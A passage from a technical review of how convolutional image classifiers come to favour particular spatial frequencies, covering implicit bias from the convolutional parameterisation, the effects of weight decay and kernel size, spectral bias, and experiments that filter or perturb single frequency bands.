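| Olshausen and Field | Data: sums of pixels, gratings or Gabor patterns | Each dataset gave its own building blocks |
| Ingrosso and Goldt | Data: no sharp edges, same covariance | Waves only, no local patterns |
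| Ingrosso and Goldt | Architecture: convolution instead of full connections | Similar local patterns |
| Chowers and Weiss | Objective: random labels instead of true ones | Nearly the same frequency profile |
| Torralba and Weiss | Objective: stronger augmentations | Local kernels instead of sinusoids |

The balance between frequencies depends mostly on the data's power spectrum and on how long training runs. Photographs, noise and random labels all lead to some whitening, so a bandpass first layer is not a sign that the network has discovered edges.

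The power spectrum of images does not by itself explain why learned kernels are local and oriented. Phase alignment in photographs can produce both properties, but only if the training objective favours sparse or independent responses, or if a nonlinear network can use the alignment. Augmentations that rescale images may also favour local kernels, but for a different reason.

Convolution imposes some locality, since no weight can lie outside the kernel, and the network does not have to learn the same pattern separately at every position. It does not constrain the values of the weights within the kernel. The eigenfunction argument therefore explains why frequency is convenient for describing kernels, but which kernels the network learns depends on the data, the objective and the path that gradient descent takes.

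None of these theories derives kernels that are both local and oriented for an ordinary classifier trained on photographs. They also mainly concern the first layer, where the input is an image with a known spectrum. The statistics of a deeper kernel's input change as the network trains.

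## How training a convolution favours some frequencies

A stack of convolutions and a stack of fully connected layers, both without ReLU, can compute the same weighted sums of an image's pixels. But when trained on the same photographs, they learn different sums, and the convolutional network's sum contains fewer frequencies. This is an implicit bias because it comes from the parameterisation and the training algorithm rather than from an explicit penalty.

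### Why small weights mean few frequencies

Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, studied a linear network with $L$ layers that sorts images into two classes. The first $L-1$ layers each convolve the image with one kernel as wide as the image itself, with wrap-around. The last layer takes a weighted sum of the result, and the sign of that sum is the predicted class. The whole network amounts to one weighted sum of the pixels, with weights $\beta$. By the convolution theorem, and with suitable scaling, each frequency of $\beta$ is a product of $L$ numbers, one from each layer:

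$$\hat\beta(u)=\hat w_1(u)\,\hat w_2(u)\cdots\hat w_L(u).$$

Suppose the product at one frequency must have magnitude $b$. The sum of the squared factors is smallest when all layers contribute equally, so that each factor has magnitude $b^{1/L}$ and the squares add up to $L\,b^{2/L}$. The Fourier transform preserves the sum of squares, so the smallest total of squared weights that can produce $\beta$ is

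$$C_{\text{conv}}(\beta)=L\sum_u|\hat\beta(u)|^{2/L}.$$

For a fully connected network, the corresponding cost is

$$C_{\text{full}}(\beta)=L\Bigl(\sum_u|\hat\beta(u)|^2\Bigr)^{1/L}.$$

This depends only on the overall size of $\beta$, which is the same when summing squares over pixels or over frequencies. Training a fully connected network therefore does not favour using few frequencies over many.

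For example, a predictor with one frequency of size 1 has the same sum of squares as a predictor with four frequencies of size 0.5.

| Layers $L$ | Convolutional, one frequency | Convolutional, four frequencies | Fully connected, either predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 11.3 | 4 |

The cost of spreading out grows with depth. (In a real-valued predictor each frequency comes with its mirror image, which doubles both convolutional costs and leaves their ratio unchanged.)

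These weight sizes matter because of how gradient descent behaves on data that a weighted sum can separate perfectly. Once every training image is classified correctly, the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so they grow without limit and only their direction converges. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that this direction is related to the smallest weights that classify every training image with a margin of at least 1. For a fully connected network of any depth, these weights give the ordinary maximum-margin classifier, the support vector machine. For a two-layer convolutional network, they give the $\beta$ that meets this margin with the smallest sum of amplitudes $|\hat\beta(u)|$.

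The convolutional penalty weights all frequencies equally, so the data determine which ones the network uses. With a single training image, the two-layer convolutional network uses only the frequency at which that image has the largest amplitude, because producing a given output there incurs the smallest penalty. The fully connected network uses every frequency in proportion to its amplitude. Photographs have their largest amplitudes at low frequencies, so training on them can favour low frequencies even though the theorem contains no such preference.

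### What the theorem assumes

The proof covers almost all separable datasets and almost all starting weights, but it assumes that the loss approaches zero and that the weights, the gradients and the phases of $\hat\beta$ each settle. It also assumes an exponential loss, a network with a single output and one channel per layer, and kernels as wide as the image. Gunasekar and colleagues expect ReLU, pooling and parallel channels to change the exact bias but not to remove its connection with sparsity in frequency.

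The result is also weaker for more than two layers, because it guarantees only that gradient descent reaches a stationary point of the objective, which may not be the minimum. With a single training image, every predictor that uses just one of the image's frequencies is a stationary point, whether that frequency is strong or weak. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect deep networks to use few frequencies, but not necessarily the strongest ones.

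Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, tested the preference for few frequencies in networks with ReLU. They added a faint pattern of randomly chosen frequencies to every CIFAR-10 image, using one pattern per class in both the training and the test set. When they reduced the share of frequencies that carried the pattern from 20 to 10 percent, the accuracy of a full-width convolutional network rose from 79.5 to 87.2 percent, while that of a fully connected network fell from 59.6 to 54.9 percent. Without any pattern, their accuracies were 52.4 and 48.5 percent. The accuracies of the linear versions changed in the same directions, so the preference extends beyond the linear case.

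### Dominant frequencies grow first

Pinson and colleagues studied how a network changes during training, which shows more directly which frequencies it comes to use. Their network has one kernel the size of the image, followed by a fully connected layer. It starts from small random weights and learns slowly on a squared-error loss. They split the correlation between images and labels into modes, patterns that range from broad distinctions between classes to finer ones.

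If each class consists of a single grating, the strength $a$ of a mode follows an S-shaped curve,

$$a(t)=\frac{s\,e^{ct}}{e^{ct}-1+s/a_0},\qquad c=\sqrt2\,n\eta s,$$

where $s$ is the mode's final strength, $a_0$ its starting value, $n$ the image width and $\eta$ the learning rate. The mode stays near zero for a while, rises quickly and levels off. Because $c$ is proportional to $s$, a mode twice as strong rises in about half the time, and the network learns the modes in stages.

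A mode usually contains many frequencies. If $|\hat\phi_j|$ is the amplitude of frequency $j$ in the mode, the kernel's power at that frequency changes at approximately the rate

$$\frac{d|\hat K_j|^2}{dt}=2n\eta\,|\hat\phi_j|\,(s-a)\,|\hat K_j|^2.$$

Suppose one frequency has twice the amplitude of another in the data, and the kernel starts with a power of 0.0001 at both. When the kernel's power at the stronger frequency has grown 10,000-fold, to 1, its power at the weaker one has grown only 100-fold, to 0.01. If the network has learned the mode by then, $s-a$ is close to zero and both stop growing, which leaves the kernel with 100 times as much power at the stronger frequency.

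The kernel thus becomes a filter for the dominant frequencies. Pinson and colleagues stress that these need not be low. When the next mode begins to rise, frequencies that the kernel already passes have an advantage, so the broad distinctions learned early influence the filter most.

Depth sharpens this selection. Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, analysed a model in which each component $\sigma$ of the predictor is a product of $N$ equal weights and has a target value $\sigma^*$. Gradient descent with very small steps gives

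$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt}=\sigma^{2-2/N}(\sigma^*-\sigma).$$

All components approach their targets at the same relative rate in a one-layer model, but with more layers, a component's growth depends on its current size. For example, suppose two components start at 0.0001 and have targets of 2 and 1. By the time the component with the larger target nears it, the other has grown about 100-fold in a two-layer model, but has only doubled in the limit of very many layers. Gissin and colleagues also trained three-layer convolutional networks with wrap-around, and the predictor's frequency components emerged one after another, from largest to smallest.

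Pinson and colleagues tested their theory on drawings of geometric shapes and on four CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cars, birds and cats). The linear convolutional network's kernel became a mixture of a few dominant frequencies, whereas a fully connected network's weights became mixtures of whole modes. On the photographs, the fully connected network had learned all the modes after about 18,000 samples and then began to overfit. The convolutional network needed far more samples but did not overfit.

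They also trained deeper networks on all ten classes, with four layers of 8×8 kernels and 16 channels per layer. The modes appeared in stages both with and without ReLU and max pooling, though later in the nonlinear network. That network also reached a lower loss, which the modes alone cannot explain. The experiment tracked the modes but not the kernels' frequency responses, so it supports learning in stages but does not show whether deep kernels filter out all but the dominant frequencies.

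### Weight decay and the training images' spectrum

Most training adds an explicit penalty, called weight decay, equal to a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights. In a linear convolutional network this is equivalent to penalising the predictor by $\lambda$ times $C_{\text{conv}}$, and Godfrey and colleagues extended the equivalence to several channels and outputs. For a single layer, a squared-error loss and frequencies that are uncorrelated across the dataset, the solution is

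$$\hat v(u)=\frac{\tau(u)}{\lambda+\tau(u)}\,\hat v_0(u),$$

where $\tau(u)$ is the variance of the training images at frequency $u$ and $\hat v_0$ is the solution without the penalty. Let $\lambda=1$, and let the variance be 100 at one cycle per image and fall as $1/f^2$. The network then keeps 99 percent of its unpenalised weight at one cycle per image, 50 percent at 10 cycles and 1 percent at 100 cycles.

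Godfrey and colleagues infer that sensitivity falls steadily with frequency in networks trained on photographs. This follows only if $\hat v_0$ is about equally large at all frequencies. But $\hat v_0$ is the covariance between a frequency and the label, divided by $\tau$, so it can be very large where the images vary little. If every frequency had the same correlation with the label, $\hat v$ would be proportional to $\sqrt\tau/(\lambda+\tau)$. In the example, that gives 0.099, 0.5 and 0.099, so the middle frequency has the largest value. Weight decay suppresses the weakest frequencies under either assumption, but whether the network responds most to the lowest frequencies depends on which ones help to identify the class.

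The experiments used gradients to measure the frequency sensitivity of networks trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 and on a high-pass-filtered version that lacked roughly the lowest quarter of the frequencies. If sensitivity follows the data, training on the filtered images should shift it towards the middle frequencies. The theory also implies that sensitivity should match the data more closely in deeper networks and with stronger weight decay.

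Networks with full-width kernels and ReLU behaved as predicted in all three respects. The predictions held less well for more ordinary designs. VGG networks trained on the original images were generally less sensitive to higher frequencies. Those trained on filtered images had a U-shaped sensitivity curve, with its minimum near the filter's cutoff. But the deepest VGGs trained on the original images were less sensitive to both low and high frequencies, which is not the predicted effect of depth. On photographs of ten ImageNet classes, the effects of depth and weight decay were weaker than on CIFAR-10.

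The U shape points to a more basic failure, because networks trained on filtered images remained sensitive to the lowest frequencies, at which those images did not vary at all. The random starting weights do not fully explain this sensitivity. Most networks' curves were roughly flat before training, and in many cases the low-frequency sensitivity increased during training. Godfrey and colleagues suspect that the nonlinear steps, the pooling and the small kernels are responsible. Small kernels are a plausible cause because their frequency responses are broad, so they can pass low frequencies along with the middle ones, and training on images without low frequencies does little to discourage this.

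ResNets, whose residual connections add each block's input to its output, showed no clear trend with depth. With stronger weight decay, their sensitivity seemed to rise with frequency, whatever the spectrum of the training images. The third exception was an AlexNet trained with a contrastive loss on synthetic images dominated by low frequencies. Its sensitivity also rose with frequency, as expected from a loss that rewards whitening, so the training objective can reverse the preference that weight decay creates.

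### Do small kernels favour high frequencies?

Ordinary classifiers use kernels much smaller than the image. Ortega Caro and colleagues argue that small kernels shared across all positions bias a network towards high frequencies. They reason from the uncertainty principle that a smaller kernel must have more of its energy at high frequencies. They offer this bias as one cause of high-frequency adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an image that are too faint to notice but alter the predicted class.

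The uncertainty principle, however, limits high-frequency and low-frequency bands of the same width equally. A row of three weights can have anywhere from 5 percent of its energy in the upper half of the frequencies (with weights 1, 1.41, 1) to 95 percent (with weights 1, −1.41, 1). A single pixel, the smallest possible kernel, has the same response at every frequency. Shrinking a kernel therefore flattens its spectrum, which raises the share of high frequencies in a blur but lowers it in a high-pass filter.

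The proof's extension to several layers also has a gap. It bounds the low-frequency share of the combined kernel by the product of the layers' shares, but that inequality holds only before each kernel's energy is scaled to 1. One binomial blur has 92 percent of its energy in the lower half of the frequencies. The bound would limit two of these blurs in a row to 85 percent, but they have 98.5 percent.

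Jagadeesan, Razenshteyn and Gunasekar (2021), in *Inductive Bias of Multi-Channel Linear Convolutional Networks with Bounded Weight Norm*, worked out what a small kernel does to the implicit cost in a two-layer linear network. With a kernel of one weight, the cost depends only on the overall size of $\beta$, as in a fully connected network. With a full-width kernel, it is the sum of amplitudes that Gunasekar and colleagues found. For two weights and a row of $D$ pixels, it is

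$$C_2(\beta)=2\sqrt D\;\inf_{-1<\alpha<1}\sqrt{\sum_u\frac{|\hat\beta(u)|^2}{1+\alpha\cos u}},$$

with $u$ in radians per pixel. A positive $\alpha$ makes low frequencies cheap and a negative $\alpha$ makes high frequencies cheap, and the formula uses whichever value gives the lower cost. A predictor for uniform brightness therefore costs as much as one for one-pixel stripes, while a predictor for a grating with a period of 4 pixels costs 1.41 times as much. For single-channel images, adding more output channels does not change the cost, whatever the kernel size.

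As with full-width kernels, the data determine which of the tied frequencies training favours. Jagadeesan and colleagues cite a result by Chulhee Yun and collaborators that training the two-weight kernel on a single example gives a low-pass or high-pass predictor, depending on the example. This is because minimising the formula for one example gives $\alpha$ the same sign as the correlation between neighbouring pixels. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar, so the small kernel becomes a blur.

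### Planted cues at different frequencies

The experiments of Ortega Caro and colleagues still need an explanation, because networks with small shared kernels did pick up high-frequency information that other networks missed. They again planted a class-specific pattern in CIFAR-10, this time confined to one ring of frequencies. The low ring covered 10 to 20 percent of the maximum frequency, the medium ring 40 to 50 percent and the high ring 80 to 90 percent. To match the photographs' own spectrum, they made the high-frequency pattern a thousand times fainter than the low-frequency one. Caro, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias*, published an extended version of the study and added the accuracies without a cue. These are the results for linear networks with three hidden layers:

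| Network | No cue (%) | Medium-frequency cue (%) | High-frequency cue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local kernels, shared across positions | 42.5 | 94.2 | 98.5 |
| Local kernels, different at each position | 42.2 | 47.4 | 54.7 |
| Full-width kernels | 40.1 | 39.8 | 41.0 |

All three networks reached 100 percent with the low-frequency cue, so the experiment could not show any difference between them at low frequencies. Local shared kernels gained almost as much from the medium cue as from the high one, which suggests that they are better at finding faint cues in general. The uncertainty principle applies to a local kernel whether or not other positions use the same weights, so it does not by itself explain why sharing is needed.

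Differences in learning rate may explain part of the gap. The 2020 version lists a rate of 0.002 for full-width kernels and 0.01 for unshared and fully connected networks, and gives both values for local shared kernels. According to Pinson and colleagues' equations, a network with a fifth of the learning rate takes five times as long to learn a weak mode. But the learning rate cannot explain the whole gap, because a fully connected network with three hidden layers and the higher rate reached only 41.2 percent with the high-frequency cue.

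The same equations suggest another cause. In a full-width kernel, the response to each frequency grows separately from its own small starting value, so the response to a faint cue may still be near zero when training ends. A small kernel has too few weights to raise its response to one frequency alone. For example, a three-pixel average that has grown to pass coarse patterns also passes one-pixel stripes at a third of their contrast. Learning the ordinary content of photographs would then also raise the response at all other frequencies, so faint cues there would be learned from a larger starting value. This explanation needs only a flat spectrum and would account for the gains at both medium and high frequencies.

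Caro and colleagues also measured the trained weights directly. On greyscale CIFAR-10, the share of the overall predictor's energy outside a fixed low band fell as the kernels grew from 3×3 to 32×32, and the effect was stronger with three hidden layers than with one. They then compared architectures by the frequency below which half of the energy lies. This frequency was higher for local shared kernels than for full-width ones on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of photographed house numbers. The results differed on MNIST digits and a similar set of clothing images. Caro and colleagues attribute this to a lack of useful high-frequency content in those images.

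### The comparison with transformers

Vision transformers have almost no convolutions, so they should lack the proposed bias. Ortega Caro and colleagues trained several on CIFAR-10 to about 80 percent accuracy and stopped training a ResNet18 at a similar accuracy. The adversarial perturbations for the transformers had more of their energy at low frequencies than those for the ResNet. Transformers with smaller patches had higher-frequency perturbations. Giving each patch position its own embedding weights, instead of one shared kernel, shifted the perturbations to even lower frequencies.

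The 2024 version repeated the comparison with publicly available ImageNet models. Perturbations had the highest frequencies for purely convolutional networks and the lowest for transformers. Hybrids of the two and networks built from fully connected layers were in between. This agrees with the CIFAR-10 results, but the public models also differ in other components and in how their developers trained them. The test with separate embedding weights changes much less at once, so it is better evidence that sharing weights matters.

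These findings are compatible with a preference for dominant frequencies, because the two lines of work make different comparisons. Godfrey and colleagues compared frequencies within a network and found that VGGs trained on photographs respond less to higher ones. Caro and colleagues compared networks and found more high-frequency energy with small kernels than with large ones. Sensitivity can fall with frequency in both kinds of network, but less steeply when the kernels are small. Full-width kernels can respond almost only to a few dominant frequencies, whereas small kernels have to pass a broad band, which stacked layers can then narrow. The high frequencies that get through matter if they help predict the label, as they do in CIFAR-10.

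### Image frequency and function frequency

A second body of work, on spectral bias, also concludes that networks learn low frequencies first, but it uses "frequency" in a different sense. *Frequency Principle* (2019) distinguishes image frequency, which is the spatial frequency of the picture, from response frequency (or function frequency), which measures how quickly the network's output changes as the whole image changes.

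A classifier can use a high image frequency and have a low function frequency, or the reverse. A linear classifier that responds only to the checkerboard uses the highest image frequency, but its output rises in a straight line as the checkerboard's contrast increases, which is about as smooth as a function can be. A classifier that depends only on mean brightness uses the lowest image frequency, but its function frequency is high if its answer switches back and forth with every small step in brightness.

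Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer fully connected ReLU network to fit a one-variable function, the sum of ten sinusoids with 5 to 50 cycles over the interval from 0 to 1. The network learned the low-frequency sinusoids first, even when the high-frequency ones had up to ten times the amplitude. After training, small random changes to the weights damaged the high-frequency components most. They then added noise to the labels of MNIST digits, using a wave whose value depended on an image's distance from the origin of pixel space. The network readily fitted low-frequency noise, which hurt its performance on unseen digits. It fitted high-frequency noise only late in training, so stopping early gave almost the same result as training on clean labels.

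One explanation comes from very wide networks, whose training behaves like regression with a fixed kernel function (a measure of similarity between inputs, unrelated to the kernel of a convolution). *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2019) proves that these networks learn the eigenfunctions of this kernel function independently, and learn those with larger eigenvalues faster. When inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, the eigenfunctions learned fastest are the smooth ones. *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks* (2022) proves that the bias also holds away from the training data, for deep networks that may include convolutional and residual layers.

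The evidence from image classifiers is less direct, because nobody can compute a Fourier transform over thousands of pixel dimensions. *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain* (2018) examines how the output varies along a single direction, the first principal component of the training images. Both a fully connected and a convolutional network learned the slow variation first. In *Spectral Bias in Practice* (2021), Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs developed ways to measure this bias in modern classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and found that these classifiers have it too. Changes to training that improved CIFAR-10 accuracy tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall but lower ones close to examples of each class.

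Pinson and colleagues say their result seems to conflict with spectral bias, because the dominant frequencies need not be low. The two are compatible because their result concerns frequencies within the images, while spectral bias concerns how rapidly a network's output varies as its input changes. Their network is linear, so its output changes at a constant rate along any direction in input space, and training cannot favour one function frequency over another.

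The data connect image frequency to the frequency of the learned function. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found that spectral bias is sensitive to the low image frequencies that dominate photographs. A simple reason is that a classifier needs a steeper function to use a weaker component of the image. If photographs vary 100 times less at a high image frequency than at a low one, the classifier's output must change 100 times faster along the high-frequency direction to separate two classes equally well. A network that learns smooth functions first therefore tends to use the strong, low image frequencies first.

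Ortega Caro and colleagues found that adversarial perturbations moved from low to high image frequencies as they trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. They present this as a sign of the frequency principle, but the shift would also follow from the order in which networks learn strong and weak image components, so the result does not show which explanation is right.

### Is weight decay a low-pass filter?

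*Frequency Regularization*, from December 2025, also studies the effect of weight decay, using a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. During training, the energy in the higher frequencies of the kernels grew to 5.5 times its starting value with no regularisation, 2.6 times with dropout (which switches off random units during training) and 2.4 times with weight decay. Test accuracy was 92.0 percent with no regularisation, 91.7 percent with dropout and 94.5 percent with weight decay. The paper concludes that weight decay acts as a low-pass filter.

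The measure cannot establish this, because it leaves out the low frequencies. Weight decay shrinks all weights, and if it halved every weight in a kernel, the high-frequency energy would fall to a quarter while the shape of the frequency response stayed the same. In a standard ResNet, normalisation after each convolution also cancels most of the effect of this scaling. The share of a kernel's energy at high frequencies would be a better measure.

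A preliminary experiment in the same paper compares function frequencies rather than image frequencies. A small fully connected network fitted a sum of three sinusoids of one variable. Moderate weight decay affected the slowest sinusoid least, lowering its explained variance by 3 percent, compared with 43 percent for the middle one and 34 percent for the fastest. This result provides little evidence about which image frequencies a convolution passes.

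The classifiers' behaviour on altered images is more informative. With weight decay, the ResNet was over 6 percentage points more accurate than the unregularised network on blurred images, but its accuracy fell faster when Gaussian noise was added. The advantage on blurred images suggests that the network depends less on fine detail. This could reflect either a built-in preference for low frequencies or a preference for whatever frequencies dominate the training images, because low frequencies dominate ordinary photographs. In full-width networks trained on Godfrey and colleagues' filtered images, however, stronger weight decay moved sensitivity towards the middle frequencies that remained, which a built-in preference for low frequencies would not explain.

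## Which frequency bands trained classifiers depend on

Training on photographs tends to favour the frequencies that dominate them, but this does not settle which frequencies a trained classifier needs. Researchers test this by changing one frequency band of the test images at a time. Some early studies reported that convolutional networks depend on fine detail that people can hardly see, while others reported that networks make little use of it. Much of the disagreement comes from three questions that are easy to confuse: whether a band is enough for recognition on its own, whether accuracy falls when the band is removed, and whether small changes within the band alter the output.

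### Why the answers can differ

Suppose a linear classifier separates two classes, labelled 1 and −1, and every image contains a coarse pattern of amplitude 10 and a fine pattern of amplitude 0.1, both with the sign of the label. The classifier multiplies the coarse amplitude by 0.1 and the fine amplitude by 5, then adds the results, so its score is 1 + 0.5 for class 1 and −1 − 0.5 for class −1. Either pattern alone gives the right sign, so each band is sufficient but not necessary. But a change of 0.4 in the fine amplitude moves the score by 2, which can reverse the decision, while the same change in the coarse amplitude moves it by only 0.04.

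The meaning of a test result also depends on whether the network was trained on filtered images. If researchers train a new network on images that contain only one band, its accuracy on similar test images measures how much information that band holds. If they test a network trained on ordinary photographs, they measure how well that network can use the band. In the second case, accuracy can fall because the network relied on the missing frequencies or because the filtered images look unlike anything in its training set. For example, a sharp cutoff leaves ripples beside every strong edge.

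### Low-pass test images

Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, combined both kinds of test. They made two altered versions of CIFAR-10. The low-pass version keeps only frequencies up to 11 cycles per image, about 37 percent of the total. The other version lacks a random tenth of the frequencies, the same ones in every image. By their own inspection, people can still recognise the objects in both. They then trained a 200-layer ResNet on each version and tested it on all of them, with these error rates:

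| Training images | Ordinary test images (%) | Low-pass test images (%) | Random frequencies missing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.2 | 23.4 | 11.3 |
| Low-pass | 6.4 | 7.1 | 17.1 |
| Random frequencies missing | 6.5 | 34.2 | 5.9 |
| All three versions | 5.4 | 7.3 | 6.3 |

The network trained on low-pass images misclassified only 7.1 percent of them, so the low frequencies hold nearly everything the task requires. The ordinary network misclassified 23.4 percent of the same images because it had come to depend on high frequencies it didn't need. A 92-layer network had a similar gap, and networks for house numbers had a smaller one. A much stricter cutoff of 4.25 cycles per image, which keeps about 6 percent of the frequencies, raised the error on house numbers from 1.9 to 8.3 percent.

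Jo and Bengio concluded that networks learn surface statistics of the training images instead of abstract concepts. The last row of the table also fits a milder reading, that a network may learn to depend on high frequencies because nothing in the training set discourages it. Training on all three versions removed most of the gap and barely reduced accuracy on ordinary images. Jo and Bengio doubted that such training teaches the network anything deeper than tolerance of the particular filters. The third row supports this doubt, since training with one filter made the network worse on images altered by the other.

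The choice of cutoff changes the result enormously. Krishnamachari and colleagues tested ordinary ResNet50 networks on CIFAR-10 and on 25 classes of ImageNet:

| Dataset | Highest frequency kept (cycles per image) | Same cutoff (cycles per pixel) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | All | All | 94.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 11 | 0.34 | 78.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7 | 0.22 | 24.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 0.16 | 18.6 |
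| ImageNet, 25 classes | All | All | 84.6 |
| ImageNet, 25 classes | 37 | 0.17 | 77.2 |
| ImageNet, 25 classes | 20 | 0.09 | 54.2 |

At a cutoff of 11 cycles per image, the CIFAR-10 result is close to Jo and Bengio's. At 7 cycles, the network's accuracy is not far above the 10 percent expected from guessing. The ImageNet network loses only 7 points of accuracy at a cutoff that is stricter in cycles per pixel, presumably because the same object covers more pixels in a larger photograph.

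"High frequency" means different things on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide and can hold at most 16 cycles along either axis, all of which would count as low frequencies in an ImageNet photograph, where the limit is 112 cycles. A finding that networks depend on high frequencies in CIFAR-10 may therefore concern the outline of a wing or an ear, and it does not apply to the fine detail of a large photograph.

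The frequencies that remain at low cutoffs are still informative, despite the steep fall in accuracy. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, placed a low-pass filter in front of a network during both training and testing. A CIFAR-10 network limited to at most 7 cycles per image along each axis reached 92.4 percent accuracy, compared with 96.3 percent for an unfiltered one. On ImageNet, a filter that kept up to 22 cycles along each axis, or 4 percent of all frequencies, lowered accuracy only from 76.2 to 70.8 percent.

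### Removing one band at a time

Low-pass filtering removes all frequencies above a cutoff, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show which of them mattered. The frequency bands being compared also hold unequal amounts of image content, because photographs vary far more at low frequencies than at high ones. Abello, Hirata and Wang (2021), in *Dissecting the High-Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tried to solve both problems. They divided the frequency plane into rings with equal energy, deleted one ring at a time from the test images and recorded how far accuracy fell. They used five rings for CIFAR-10 and house numbers, and ten for photographs of animals from ImageNet and for a set of faces, both at 160×160 pixels.

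The most important ring depended on the dataset. It was the third or fourth of five on CIFAR-10 and the second or third on house numbers, while the lower rings mattered most on the larger images. VGG, ResNet and DenseNet lost different amounts of accuracy, but their curves had much the same shape, and deeper versions behaved like shallower ones. Abello and colleagues found no clear evidence for or against a general high-frequency bias, and suspected that the pattern comes more from the data than from the architecture.

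The rings have equal energy but unequal variance, because Abello and colleagues define a frequency's energy as the magnitude of its Fourier coefficient, whereas variance depends on the squared magnitude. In photographs, amplitude falls roughly as $1/f$, while the number of frequencies at distance $f$ from the centre grows in proportion to $f$. Rings with equal total amplitude are therefore about equally wide, and their variance falls roughly as $1/f$. Removing a low-frequency ring changes the pixels more than removing a high-frequency one, which could account for part of the importance of low-frequency rings on the larger images.

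Abello and colleagues also divided each loss of accuracy by the mean squared change in the pixels. Middle and high frequencies ranked highest by this measure on every dataset, although low-frequency rings caused a larger total loss on large photographs.

### What networks can do with high frequencies alone

In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-18 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and split each test image into frequencies below and above 12 cycles per image. For some images, the network correctly classified the high-frequency part, which people can barely see, but misclassified the low-frequency part, which looks almost the same as the original.

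These examples are uncommon. *High-frequency component helps explain the generalization of convolutional neural networks* (Wang, 2020), a later account for a general audience, puts their number at about 600, and the CIFAR-10 test set contains 10,000 images. Wang argues that networks learn a mixture of frequencies because high frequencies happen to correlate with the labels and nothing in ordinary training stops a network from using them, not because networks prefer high frequencies.

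Lin, Gao and Sang (2022), in *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification*, measured average accuracy over the whole test set. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified 43.2 percent of images correctly from the frequencies above 10 cycles per image, 27.2 percent from those above 12 and 14.3 percent from those above 14. Above 16, where only the corners of the frequency plane remain, it did no better than guessing. Networks of this kind can classify images from high frequencies alone, but only moderately well, and their accuracy falls sharply as the cutoff rises.

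Networks classify filtered images better when they are trained on them. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on heavily filtered photographs. Accuracy exceeded 50 percent on high-pass images whose content is almost invisible unless amplified, and 30 percent on low-pass images that look like blobs of colour. Both bands therefore contain enough information to distinguish many of the 1,000 classes.

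Wang and colleagues trained networks on only the high or only the low frequencies of CIFAR-10 images and tested them on the original images. Networks trained on frequencies up to 12 cycles per image reached 75.2 percent accuracy. Those trained on frequencies above 12 correctly classified 98 percent of their training images but only 10.0 percent of the originals, which is no better than guessing. Wang and colleagues conclude that low frequencies generalise better.

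However, the experiment also changes the test images. A network trained only on high frequencies has had no training on low ones, which are far stronger in the original images. Wang and colleagues also rescaled the filtered training images to the normal range of pixel values, so fine detail was much fainter in the originals than in the training images. Failure under these conditions is weak evidence about whether high frequencies can identify the class. A test on new high-pass images, like the one by Yin and colleagues, provides better evidence.

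### Error maps for single frequencies

Yin and colleagues also measured how sensitive ordinary networks are to each frequency. For each frequency, they added a grating to every colour channel of the test images, randomly choosing whether to swap its light and dark stripes, and recorded the error rate. Plotting this rate at the grating's position in the frequency plane shows which frequencies cause the network to make the most errors.

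All gratings in a map have the same norm, which is the square root of the sum of squared pixel values. A grating of amplitude $A$ on an $N\times N$ image has a norm of about $AN/\sqrt2$. The norm was 4 for CIFAR-10 and 15.7 for ImageNet, so the amplitudes were about 0.18 and 0.10, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Stripes of this strength are easy to see but do not hide the object. The ImageNet map extends only to 31 cycles per image along each axis, a little over a quarter of the Nyquist limit.

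On both datasets, ordinary networks made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. On ImageNet, some gratings of the mapped strength reduced accuracy to below 30 percent, and some with an amplitude of about 0.15 reduced it to below 10 percent. The networks were least vulnerable at the low frequencies, where photographs vary most. The theory of Godfrey and colleagues would predict the opposite, because it holds that networks are most sensitive at the frequencies where their training images have the most power. However, they tested the theory with gradients, not with strong gratings.

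Training can change which frequencies a network is vulnerable to. When Yin and colleagues added random pixel noise to the CIFAR-10 training images, or trained on adversarial perturbations, the networks became much more resistant to high-frequency gratings but less resistant to those with the lowest frequencies. For noise of at most one cycle per image along each axis, the normally trained network's error rate was less than half that of the other two.

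The trade-off also appeared with more natural kinds of image damage. Grainy noise has a larger share of high frequencies than photographs do, while fog and reduced contrast mainly change low frequencies. Training with pixel noise raised accuracy on images with one type of grainy noise from 68 to 92 percent, but lowered it from 90 to 72 percent on foggy images and from 82 to 57 percent on images with reduced contrast.

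Another experiment shows a limit to what such maps can predict. Yin and colleagues constructed random noise with the same average amplitude as fog at every frequency and added it to the training images. This made the network more resistant to low-frequency gratings, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74 to 46 percent. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones because it needs the low ones to recognise objects. The result may also reflect what an average spectrum leaves out, namely phase and how the corruption relates to the underlying image.

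### Gradient-based measures

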